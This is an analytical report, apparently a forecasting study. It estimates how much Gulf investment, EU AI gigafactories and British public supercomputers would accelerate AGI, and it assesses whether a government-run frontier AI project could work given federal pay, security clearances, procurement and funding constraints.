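Gulf funds invest in frontier AI most directly by buying shares in the companies that build it. Besides its stake in the American Stargate, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025. In November 2026, funds in the region were reportedly discussing joining an OpenAI funding round of $20–30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

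If Gulf funds put up $10 billion of that and OpenAI spends it all on computing, the money would add 1.4 percent to the four largest companies' capital spending. At fivefold annual growth and fixed prices, that would gain three days. If lenders add $3 for every $1 of new equity, the gain rises to twelve days. If prices also rise with demand, at an elasticity of supply of 0.5, the gain falls to four days.

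Even those days are gained only if nobody else would have bought the shares. While investors are competing for them, Gulf money mostly changes who owns OpenAI. In a slump, the same $10 billion could let a developer keep buying chips after other investors had left, and a fund that can wait decades for its return is more likely than most to keep investing.

### Quick sites

As with faster American permits, a Gulf site adds to the world's computing only if its chips would otherwise have sat in storage.

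The UAE can add power quickly because state-backed companies plan the power plants, the lines and much of the demand together. A $6.1 billion solar project with batteries should supply 1 GW around the clock from 2027. A 1 GW gas plant for data centers at Al Dhafra has $980 million of financing. That is about a quarter of the cost per gigawatt of the gas plants for OpenAI's Ohio campus, though the two figures may not cover the same things. None of this power is spare today. The National calculates that the full 5 GW campus would use a quarter as much electricity as the whole country used in 2025.

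Construction has not been unusually fast by AI companies' standards. If Khazna hands over 200 MW in December 2026, that will be 19 months after the announcement. xAI built its first Colossus cluster in just over four months.

At two-thirds of a kilowatt per H100-equivalent, 200 MW can power about 300,000 of them. That is 0.45 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2026, if the stock has grown 3.3-fold in a year. If all of those chips would otherwise have sat in storage, the site would bring AGI forward by a day and a half. A gigawatt in mid-2027, which is sooner than anyone has promised, would bring it forward by about four days.

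OpenAI could use the Abu Dhabi site to serve users in Asia and Africa instead of training models there, which would free the same number of American chips for research. This would still be a gain only if the Abu Dhabi chips were extra.

### Extra orders for chips

Gulf orders also raise demand, which may lead suppliers to expand. If Humain really bought 200,000 Nvidia chips a year, its orders would equal 3.4 percent of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. With an elasticity of supply of 0.5, world output would rise by about 1.1 percent, which would bring AGI two and a half days earlier. The other two-thirds of Humain's chips would otherwise have gone to other buyers.

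Gulf money would add more to the supply of chips if it paid for factories. Abu Dhabi tried this in 2009, when its state investors took over AMD's chip factories to create GlobalFoundries, but the company gave up developing the most advanced processes in 2018. The current Gulf programs spend most of their money on data centers, which need scarce chips, and little on making more chips.

### Licenses and control

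The UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centers and cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology, according to Reuters. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) calls this kind of bargain "compute diplomacy".

The UAE has since won much easier terms. A rule that took effect on July 10, 2026 lets UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, import advanced AI chips without a license, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Eight American companies can do the same, among them OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI but not Anthropic. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have this right only until April 6, 2027. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply again. MGX still needs licenses, though the Commerce Department says it intends to treat MGX's applications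 favorably.

The department issued the July rule without asking for public comment and could change it the same way. It has already tightened other rules. Since November 19, 2026, any data center anywhere that rents more than a set amount of computing to Chinese companies has needed a license for its advanced chips, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A Gulf state that fell out with Washington could keep its existing chips but would struggle to replace them.

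Saudi Arabia still depends on case-by-case approvals, and much of its new capacity will go to foreign customers. An unnamed American client is due to get 50 of the 84 MW in Humain's latest Nvidia deal, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), and the Dutch company Nebius has a preliminary agreement for half of the first 100 MW at Neom. Humain's chief executive wants to rely less on money from the Saudi sovereign fund, so the company is looking for outside investors and signing customers before it builds.

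### War and oil

The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, has turned data centers into targets. In March Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and claimed to show its location, next to an air base that hosts American troops.

Ma argues that the Gulf passed this test, since the strikes hit only three of its 233 data centers and operators rerouted the work. But that count understates the damage, because Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, six months after the strikes. The danger also remains. In October, a Houthi attack on Riyadh's main airport killed at least 13 people, and Saudi Arabia postponed its flagship investment conference.

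The UAE is now likely to spread the later phases of the campus across the country, according to four of the six people who spoke to Reuters. The new plans also include air defenses and possibly some underground buildings. G42 says work is going as planned. Several smaller sites are harder to destroy in one attack, but each needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling, and they are less suited to large training runs than a single campus.

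A small risk of losing a site can outweigh the savings from cheap electricity. If Gulf electricity cost 5 cents less per kilowatt-hour than American electricity, a 1 GW site running all year would save about $440 million. If the site and its chips cost $50 billion, a 1 percent chance each year of losing everything would mean an expected loss of $500 million a year.

The war also threatens the money. *War in the Middle East & Rising Interest Rates Threaten the Funding* (Weber, Sriram and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September falling oil exports were cutting into the Gulf states' revenue, though their funds were staying in AI "for now". Key4biz's *AI, la guerra mette a rischio 100 miliardi di dollari di investimenti* claims, with little evidence, that in April the governments were considering diverting some investment to their militaries. This weakens the case that Gulf money would cushion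 a slump, because a wider war could cut the funds' income and raise American developers' borrowing costs at the same time.

### A frontier run in the Gulf?

The Gulf could host a large training run soon. If 300,000 H100-equivalents in Abu Dhabi worked for 100 days at 40 percent of their rated speed, they would perform

3 × 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ = 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP

or two and a half times the training compute of Grok 3. On the fourfold trend used earlier, the largest private run would be about five times bigger by the end of 2026. A full gigawatt of the same chips would match that run, but by the end of 2027 it would be down to a quarter of the frontier.

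OpenAI or another American developer would almost certainly direct any such run. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, describes Stargate UAE mainly as a way to connect Emirati agencies and businesses to the best existing models. G42's 35,000 licensed chips could perform only about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, less than training Grok 3 took in early 2025.

The Emiratis do train their own models. In 2023 Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens (pieces of text). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little under a fifth of GPT-4's total. The country's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, also points to the Arabic model Jais and the reasoning model K2 Think (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). The first version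 of K2 Think was adapted from a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen.

Abu Dhabi could afford a frontier research team. Mubadala, one of its funds, manages about $385 billion, and the 500-person team priced earlier at $5 billion a year would take 1.3 percent of that annually. But few frontier researchers live in the Gulf, and those who moved there would be leaving employers with many more chips for a country that came under missile attack in 2026. The July rule would let an Emirati government agency import chips for a national project without a license. The agency would still need Nvidia to sell it the chips during a shortage, and the US government to keep the rule unchanged after learning the project's purpose.

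## What do European and British public computers add?

The computing power that European and British public machines add will probably bring AGI forward by less than a day. AGI could come a few more days earlier if researchers who use the machines find better methods. The European Union plans seven much larger centers, called AI gigafactories, but by early December 2026 it had not chosen any sites. Their main purpose is sovereignty, meaning European control over the computers and the data on them.

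### From AI factories to gigafactories

The EU and its partner countries buy supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). An "AI factory" is one of these supercomputers with staff who help companies use it. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026) reports 19 AI factories and 13 smaller "antennas", which give startups and small companies free support. The most powerful machine, JUPITER, opened in Jülich, Germany, in September 2025 and has about 24,000 H100-equivalents.

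The legal basis for the gigafactories is the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which took effect in January. Its preamble says that the best AI factories can develop "mainly middle-range AI models" and that the next frontier models will need sites with at least three to four times as many advanced processors. This standard is relative to Europe's best computer, JUPITER, and three to four times JUPITER's capacity is only 75,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The largest private site already had 80,000 in August 2024.

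EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) sets out two sizes of gigafactory, each built in two stages.

| | Medium (four planned) | Large (three planned) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, minimum H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Full size, minimum H100-equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Full size, minimum power | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money for the first stage | €100 million | €200 million |
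| EU money for the expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The chips Nvidia ships in 2026 average almost four H100-equivalents each, so about 26,000 of them would meet the minimum for the large sites, though press reports often describe these sites as having 100,000 chips.

### Who pays

Only the €1 billion in the first row of EU money is firm. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028–34, which the member states and the European Parliament have not agreed. National governments must at least match what the EU pays, which would bring public support to €10 billion. The original plan was for €20 billion, according to e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování*. The Commission hopes that private investors will add another €20 billion.

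Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, citing Politico, reports that eighteen governments had promised about €3 billion by the end of July. That covers the first stage but is €2 billion less than needed to match the EU's maximum contribution for both stages. The Dutch government declined to contribute, saying it had no room in its budget.

The EU and the states will sign offtake agreements to buy computing time for five years after a site opens, rather than pay for construction directly. If the states match the €1 billion that the EU has firmly committed, the payments will total about €400 million a year across all seven sites.

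The EU also pays at most 17 percent of what a project spends on computing equipment, and the states' matching money raises the public share to at most 34 percent. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories* explains that equipment spending excludes the building and general utilities. EuroHPC JU expects a gigafactory to cost at least €4–5 billion. If a €5 billion project spends €4 billion on equipment, the EU can pay at most €680 million, well below the advertised €1 billion for a large site. The public share of the whole project is then at most 27 percent.

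### A year of postponements

The call for bids was due at the end of 2025 but opened on July 30, 2026, with a deadline of November 12. In October the Commission moved the deadline to December 3 because no bids had arrived, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days, so the lack of bids alone proves little, but the deadlines have since moved again. Bids for medium sites are now due on February 4, 2027, to give governments time to pass their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). On November 25 the deadline for large sites was moved to December 30. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had called the first delay "very regrettable", ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para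 ligação à rede elétrica* (2026) reports.

EuroHPC JU's governing board will choose the winners with advice from independent experts and a financial institution. National governments have no part in judging the bids. According to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*, decisions are expected in early 2027 and the first construction later that year.

Several groups are preparing bids for AI gigafactories. Telefónica and Banco Santander are in a Spanish consortium, and Telia and Nokia want to spread a gigafactory across Finland, Sweden, Estonia and Latvia. Deutsche Telekom is still wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. Portugal has promised its project a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes, roughly 250 MW, and up to €200 million for computing time. The Portuguese part would cost about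 €4 billion, most of which would have to come from other sources, according to ABC Color's *Portugal declara de interés estratégico la candidatura a una gigafábrica de IA* (2026).

Winning gigafactory bidders must open the first stage within 18 months of signing a contract. A data center in Poland takes 49 months on average, including about 25 months of waiting for official decisions and appeals, according to an industry analysis in Rzeczpospolita's *Europa zbuduje siedem gigafabryk AI. Polska chce zgarnąć jedną z nich*. The 18-month limit therefore favors sites that already have land, permits and power, which are also the sites most likely to go ahead without EU money. České Radiokomunikace, a Czech bidder, is already building near Prague and says its data center will operate even if its bid fails.

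### How large they will be when they open

The Commission wants the first sites running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). If contracts are signed in spring 2027, the sites would have until autumn 2028 to start running. If Epoch AI's trend continues, the largest private site will by then hold at least 8 million H100-equivalents, 200 times as many as the first stage of a large gigafactory. The trend may not last that long, but OpenAI's New Mexico campus should have 5.1 million by the end of 2028. The seven gigafactories together would have 220,000 in their first stage and 600,000 at full size.

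The next table shows how much computation each machine could do if one user had all of it for 100 days at 40 percent of its rated speed. For comparison, training Grok 3 took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Machine | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days | Share of Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | 5,448 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 5% |
| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 | 8.3 × 10²⁵ | 21% |
| Large gigafactory, first stage | 40,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 35% |
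| Large gigafactory, full size | 100,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 86% |
| All seven at full size, combined | 600,000 | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 520% |

If private runs have grown fourfold a year since Grok 3, the largest one passed the last row around April 2026.

These are minimum sizes, and a consortium may build more. At current efficiency, 150 MW could run about 225,000 H100-equivalents, enough to train nearly two Grok 3s in 100 days. Building out the full 150 MW would cost about $7.5 billion at the $50 billion per gigawatt estimated earlier for OpenAI's Ohio campus. The EU would not raise its contribution, so private investors would have to pay for nearly all the extra chips.

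### Isambard-AI and British plans

Britain's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and opened fully in July 2025, less than two years after the government announced it. A first stage with 168 chips had started work in 2024. The full machine has 5,448 Nvidia GH200s, each of which combines a conventional processor with a chip about as fast as an H100. In 100 days it could deliver

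5,448 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ = 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

or about 90 percent of GPT-4's training compute. Grok 3 would take it almost six years. The advertised speed of 21 exaflops makes Isambard-AI look slightly faster than Lux, the Genesis Mission's first machine, but that figure assumes a shortcut that skips zeros in the calculation. Without it, Isambard-AI is about half as fast as Lux.

Its users are mostly academics, in fields from medicine to language models, and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models.

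In August 2024 Britain's new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of its predecessor's computing plans, including £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. In June 2025 it revived the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million. The machine is for science in general, so only part of its work will be AI.

The British government also aims to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. Twenty supercomputers the size of Isambard would have about 109,000 H100-equivalents, roughly as many as one large gigafactory. Reaching that total in five years requires growth of about 80 percent a year. The large developers' fleets have been growing more than threefold a year, so British researchers would fall further behind even if the government met its target.

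Two other policies mainly help companies. AI growth zones, the first at Culham in Oxfordshire, offer private data centers easier planning approval and better access to power. The Sovereign AI Unit, announced with up to £500 million, supports British AI firms. The full amount is less than 0.1 percent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are spending on capital projects in 2026, though it could matter a lot to a startup.

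### Sharing and frontier training

Public computers have many users, and critics argue that this rules out frontier training however many chips the computers have. Suppose the EU and the states received 34 percent of a full-size large gigafactory's time and divided it equally among 100 projects. Each project would get about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, or 6 percent of the compute used to train GPT-4.

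The tender makes an exception when a public buyer needs to train a very large model. The operator should then supply the chips in a single block, but only "on a best-efforts basis and to the extent possible". Commercial customers will use the same machine, and an operator that depends on their fees has little reason to turn them away for three months.

EuroLLM-9B, an open model from late 2024, shows what sharing has meant so far. A group of European universities and companies trained it on MareNostrum 5, EuroHPC's machine in Barcelona, using about 400 of its 4,480 H100s. The model has 9 billion parameters and learned from 4 trillion tokens, so training took about

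6 × 9 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10¹² = 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP

or 1 percent of GPT-4's total. The whole of Isambard-AI could do that in a little over a day. In its developers' own tests, EuroLLM-9B beat other European open models of its size and roughly matched Google's small Gemma 2 model across European languages. That is a respectable result, and useful to speakers of languages that American companies neglect. It was never close to the frontier.

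Demand for large training runs may also be low. Industry experts told the outlet Reporter that very few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. They also complained that the rules require an even split between training models and using them, when actual demand is about 30 to 70. The tender's terms are slightly different. They divide the publicly bought time between development tools and ready-made AI services, evenly at medium sites and 60 to 40 at large ones. Under the tender, much of the public time will still go to running existing models for government offices and small firms.

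### Effects on the date of AGI

If the first stage of all seven gigafactories opened in mid-2028 and none of their chips would otherwise have been in use, they would add about 0.05 percent to the world's stock, assuming it keeps growing 3.3-fold a year. That would put the stock four hours ahead of where it would otherwise be. If growth slowed to a doubling each year from mid-2026, the gain would be 19 hours.

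Their orders could encourage chipmakers to expand. If all seven sites had bought their full minimum in 2026, they would have raised demand for Nvidia's chips by 2.6 percent. With an elasticity of supply of 0.5, that would have increased output by just under 1 percent and brought AGI forward by two days. But the sites will spread their purchases over several years in a much larger market, so the effect will be smaller.

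Research on public computers is a better reason to expect some acceleration. At the growth rates used earlier, a published method that made everyone's algorithms 2 percent more efficient would bring AGI almost three days closer, and Isambard-AI is large enough for academics to develop one. But it is hard to know how many such discoveries would have been made anyway, since university researchers can also rent chips or take jobs at companies.

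People also learn to use large clusters by working on public machines. Some will join frontier developers, including London-based Google DeepMind. Others will go to startups or stay in universities, and their experience takes years to produce results.

Safety research on public computers could make AGI arrive later or earlier. Tests might reveal a danger that makes a developer delay a model, but the research might also produce safeguards that let the developer continue sooner.

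### The case for sovereignty

Supporters can accept all of these figures and still want the machines. In a 2025 speech quoted in Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said, "A European AI is essential for our future independence." A hospital or ministry that runs AI on an American company's cloud may expose its data to American courts, and could lose the service in a political dispute. To avoid those risks, Europe needs enough reliable computing under European law, but it doesn't need the world's largest training run.

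Some of the tender's requirements support this aim. A European-controlled company must coordinate each site, operating data must stay in the EU, and a public body must approve changes of ownership. Bidders must also plan to have European-controlled software running within four years of opening.

The gigafactories' chips will still be American (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*). The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the winning bidders get them, and it encourages but does not require the use of European chips. The US government could still restrict replacements, as it could in the Gulf.

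American cloud companies may also become large customers. The tender exempts the services they sell from the sovereignty rules, though users of those services must still be screened. KI Bundesverband (2026), a German AI industry association, wants to exclude any consortium in which a non-European cloud company has a dominant position. That would make European control more credible, and gigafactories are supposed to reduce Europe's dependence on such companies. But these companies are often the ones best able to fill a gigafactory from its first day, so the exclusion could deprive a project of the customer whose long contract persuades banks to lend.

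## Could a government run a frontier AI project well?

A government could probably run a frontier AI project well if it hired existing labs as contractors and left their teams intact. Moving the researchers into a federal agency would be much riskier, because low pay, slow security clearances and staff departures could delay the project by as much time as pooling the labs' chips would save.

### Federal pay and hiring

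Federal law ties the cap on an ordinary civil servant's salary to the pay of senior officials. The cap is $197,200 in 2026, according to NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*. The Office of Personnel Management lists higher caps for senior scientists in *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* and for cabinet secretaries in *Salary Table No. 2026-EX*. This report's table compares these caps with Anthropic's employee costs, which TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* took from the company's stock-offering documents.

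| Position | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Ordinary civil servant, maximum | $197,200 |
| Senior federal scientist, maximum | $228,000 |
| Cabinet secretary | $253,100 |
| Anthropic, average cost per employee without stock | about $460,000 |
| Anthropic, average cost per employee with stock | about $1.29 million |

The Anthropic figures are its latest quarterly cost multiplied by four. They include benefits and payroll taxes, so actual pay is lower. Even with a bigger budget, the project could not close the gap unless Congress exempted it from the pay ceilings, as it has exempted several bank regulators.

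A government would find it harder to match stock than salary. Anthropic's stock compensation reached $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as much as a year earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that the company's outstanding options at the end of June were worth $98.2 billion more than it would cost to exercise them, and that almost half of that value was in options that holders could not yet exercise. A government that took over Anthropic would have to honor its stock awards or offer staff something of similar value to stay.

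Hiring is slow too. Starr's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* puts the federal government's average time to hire at 87 days, against a target of 80. That is down from 101 days in fiscal 2023, according to FEDmanager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines*.

Tech Force, a program to bring early-career technologists into government for two years, is a recent test of government hiring. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) planned to recruit about 1,000 people at $150,000 to $200,000 a year, MeriTalk reported. LawAI's *US Tech Force* says OPM could use a hiring authority that skips some of the usual steps. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, wanted the first group in place by the end of March 2026, according to Fortune (2025). By mid-November he had about 500 people, though he said the program was going "really well", according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has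 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

That is about 45 people a month since the launch. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees to 5,300 in 21 months, or more than 200 a month.

### Clearances, foreign researchers and secrecy

An initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee takes 243 days on average, according to ClearanceJobs, a job site for people with clearances. Starting the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and the decision 126. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), investigations at this level fell from 157 days to 60 for the fastest 90 percent of cases, not counting the decision. The backlog of investigations fell by 56 percent during 2025, according to *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*, but rose from 98,000 cases in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the summer.

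Some workers on a new project could start without waiting eight months for a final clearance decision. The Council estimates that about 80 percent of workers start after a preliminary decision, although many of them do not need Top Secret access. Leaders can also intervene, as General Groves did in 1943 when he ordered Robert Oppenheimer's clearance over the objections of his own security officers.

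Foreign citizens cannot hold a clearance. They can get only limited access to a single program, no higher than Secret, according to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Many of them are American citizens, so a classified project would exclude a smaller share, but that share could include people who are hard to replace. All 11 researchers Meta named for its superintelligence lab in 2025 were immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

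In June 2026, a Commerce Department order unintentionally tested what happens when an AI company's foreign staff lose access to its models. On June 12, the department told Anthropic that the company needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, including its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

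Just Security recommends graded vetting instead. Most employees would need only a basic check. Those who use unreleased models would need a deeper one, and the few who could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) would need the strictest. Labs would log the prompts and outputs of internal models, because a model can generate restricted information that was never in a file. These measures would let most foreign researchers keep working on an unclassified project. But Chinese citizens would still need individual licenses for controlled work, and could not do that work while their applications were pending.

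Secrecy also slows the work of people who have clearance. Groves wanted each scientist to know only what his own task required, but Oppenheimer held regular meetings at Los Alamos where researchers discussed the whole problem. This openness helped them solve problems across divisions, but it also helped Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, pass the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. An AI project would face the same tradeoff between security and speed, since an engineer who cannot see why another team's training run failed may repeat the failure.

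### Buying computers before they age

A company that loses a federal contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which has 100 days to decide. Work on the contract must normally stop in the meantime. Lawsuits can last much longer. The Pentagon asked for bids on a single large cloud contract in 2018 and chose Microsoft in 2019, but Amazon sued. The Pentagon canceled the contract in 2021 and signed replacement agreements with four companies in December 2022, more than four years after it first asked for bids.

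Technical changes also cause delays. Argonne National Laboratory announced in 2015 that its Aurora supercomputer would be delivered in 2018. Intel abandoned the chip the design depended on, Argonne ordered a much larger machine, and researchers worldwide got access only in January 2025. If a dollar buys 30 percent more computing power each year, an agency that chooses its hardware three years before a machine opens gets less than half the computing power the same money would buy on opening day.

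Agencies can move faster when they avoid a conventional purchase. The Pentagon's "other transaction" agreements with AI developers, for example, avoid most procurement rules. The Energy Department and AMD shared the cost of Lux, the Genesis supercomputer. They announced it in October 2025, aiming to open it in early 2026, but it opened 13 months after the announcement. xAI built a far larger cluster in about four months.

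### Money across elections

Congress normally provides money one year at a time, and it last passed all its regular spending bills on schedule in 1996. By the end of October 2026, a month into the fiscal year, the House had passed three of the twelve bills and the Senate none, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). Another stopgap funding bill could last until March 2027. Since stopgaps generally bar new programs, a project planned to start in October could be delayed by five months.

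A government shutdown would also delay security clearances. Nearly a month into one shutdown, an expert quoted in *BI industry could take up to “3 months”, return to normal caseload* expected background investigations to need about three months to get close to normal.

Congress can avoid these gaps by providing several years of funding at the start. It did so in the CHIPS Act, and companies could plan around the money even after the presidency changed hands. But a later president can still renegotiate awards, as Trump did when his administration took shares in Intel.

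### Warp Speed, CHIPS and the Fifth Generation

The Manhattan Project had one accountable leader and top priority for supplies, and it pursued several technical approaches at once. Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop Covid-19 vaccines, worked in a similar way in 2020, but private companies made the vaccines. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drugmaker GSK, led the scientific side, and General Gustave Perna ran logistics.

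The program supported six vaccines of three different types and paid to manufacture several of them before trials showed they worked. It promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorized the vaccine. Pfizer took no federal development money and won authorization on December 11, seven months after the program's launch. The government also committed up to $2.1 billion to a vaccine from Sanofi and GSK and up to $1.2 billion to one from AstraZeneca, but neither reached the American market. Officials accepted that some of this money would be wasted because each month of the pandemic cost far more.

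Warp Speed still missed its first target of 300 million doses by January 2021. Companies had released about 64 million by the end of that month. Its success also owed much to earlier work, since Moderna had designed its vaccine in January 2020, before the program existed. The government mostly added manufacturing that companies would otherwise have postponed until they had trial results. Regulators could also set criteria for success, including at least 50 percent effectiveness in a trial. AGI has no such test, but a government could pay several labs for narrower results, such as a model that finds flaws in critical software at an agreed rate.

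CHIPS Act subsidies took longer. President Biden signed the law in August 2022. The Commerce Department announced its first preliminary award 16 months later and completed TSMC's $6.6 billion award in November 2024, 27 months after the signing. TSMC's first Arizona fab began volume production around then, but its construction had started in 2021, before the law passed. Micron's new Idaho fab is a better test because Micron broke ground a month after the signing. It expected the first wafers in mid-2027, almost five years later. Most of that time went to construction. Micron kept building during the two years the government spent negotiating terms to protect taxpayers, so the negotiations delayed the subsidy more than the fab.

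Japan's Fifth Generation project, which the trade ministry launched in 1982, shows the risk of a state committing too early to one technical approach. Over ten years the ministry spent about 54 billion yen, roughly $400 million, on machines that would reason by carrying out many logical steps in parallel. Companies lent researchers to a central institute, which built working prototypes and trained many computer scientists. But ordinary computers improved so quickly that customers had little reason to buy special machines for logic, and AI research moved toward statistical methods. In 1992 the ministry released the software for free.

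The project's managers had tied the hardware, the programming language and the institute to the same theory of intelligence, so they could not easily change course. This was a greater weakness than any shortage of money or staff. A national AGI project that put everything into scaling up one kind of model would take the same risk. Keeping several labs at work on different approaches would reduce that risk but leave fewer chips for the largest training run.

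### What a takeover would cost

Pooling the five leading labs' chips would make a fleet of a given size available about a year early but bring a given capability forward by only four to six months. If a takeover stopped all progress at the labs for a while, the net gain would be the gain from pooling minus the length of the stall:

| Length of stall | Pooling gains 4 months | Pooling gains 6 months | Pooling gains 12 months |
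|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | +3 | +5 | +11 |
| 3 months | +1 | +3 | +9 |
| 6 months | −2 | 0 | +6 |
| 9 months | −5 | −3 | +3 |
| 12 months | −8 | −6 | 0 |

A six-month stall therefore leaves half of a full year's gain, but nothing of the gain in capability.

This is too pessimistic in one respect. Chipmakers would keep delivering during the disruption, so the project would lose research time but not a matching amount of hardware. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, algorithms account for

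ln 3 / ln 12 = 0.44

or 44 percent of progress. A six-month halt in research then costs 2.7 months, and pooling still gains 3.4 months overall. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, they account for 62 percent of progress. The same halt costs 3.7 months and almost cancels the gain of about four. The break-even halt is about 14 months with threefold improvement and six and a half months with tenfold.

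A permanent slowdown would matter more than a short stall. If security rules and staff departures slowed research by 20 percent for two years after a six-month halt, the project would lose another two to three months. It would then finish about a month ahead with threefold algorithmic improvement, or almost three months behind with tenfold improvement.

The length of the halt is a guess, but security clearances alone could account for much of it. If half the researchers waited eight months for clearances while the other half kept working, the project would lose as much work as if everyone stopped for four months. Lawsuits and negotiations over stock would add to that loss.

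### Would the state slow the labs down?

The argument that a government would run such a project badly starts with incentives. A lab can cancel a failing training run in an afternoon, move its chips to another idea and pay whatever a key researcher asks. An official has to defend such choices to auditors, legislators and losing bidders, who can see wasted money more easily than lost time. Starr describes a similar problem in federal hiring, where an employee who tries AI risks accusations of misuse while others benefit from faster hiring. Adam Thierer argues against state direction more broadly in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calling demands for central management or ownership a recurring response to new technology.

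The 2025–26 evidence mostly supports this view for work the government does itself. Federal pay ceilings are a fraction of what Anthropic spends per employee, and even a favored program hired only half the people it wanted. The export order of June 2026 also shows that a fast government decision can be disruptive. But these cases involve agencies hiring staff and writing rules, and a government can pay researchers without employing them.

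Contractor-run laboratories are the established alternative. The government owns the land, buildings and equipment and chooses the mission, while a university or company employs the staff and manages the work. Sixteen of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories operate this way, including Los Alamos, which the University of California began running in 1943. Their scientists are not civil servants, so the federal pay tables do not apply. In 2024 the government would reimburse a contractor for up to about $650,000 of any one employee's pay, but agencies can make exceptions to the limit for scientists. The government can also avoid the limit by paying a fixed price for a result, as it did with Pfizer.

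Clearance rules would still apply, so employees couldn't see classified material until the government had cleared their company (eCFR). DCSA, the Pentagon agency that vets companies, aims to finish within 14 days in 90 percent of cases, including checks on foreign ownership. Vetting might take longer for labs with shareholders in Abu Dhabi or Qatar. Most staff could continue their unclassified work in the meantime, so a one-month halt would be more plausible than a six-month one, and would delay progress by only two to three weeks.

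Contracts do not guarantee independence, however. In 2015, a commission that Congress created to review the national laboratories reported that the Energy Department was supposed to decide only what the laboratories worked on, but had drifted into directing how they did the work. A frontier AI project would attract far more political attention. AI companies would also have to want the job. Government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*, and one administration has already ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's models.

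The harder problem is that pooling chips conflicts with keeping teams intact. If five contractors keep their own chips, they avoid the disruption of a merger but gain nothing from pooling. If the government gives all the chips to one contractor, that team can carry on as before with many more chips, but the other four can't run their experiments, and their researchers have a strong reason to leave. The joint training run described earlier would be the least disruptive way to pool chips, because it borrows only a tenth of each lab's research compute.

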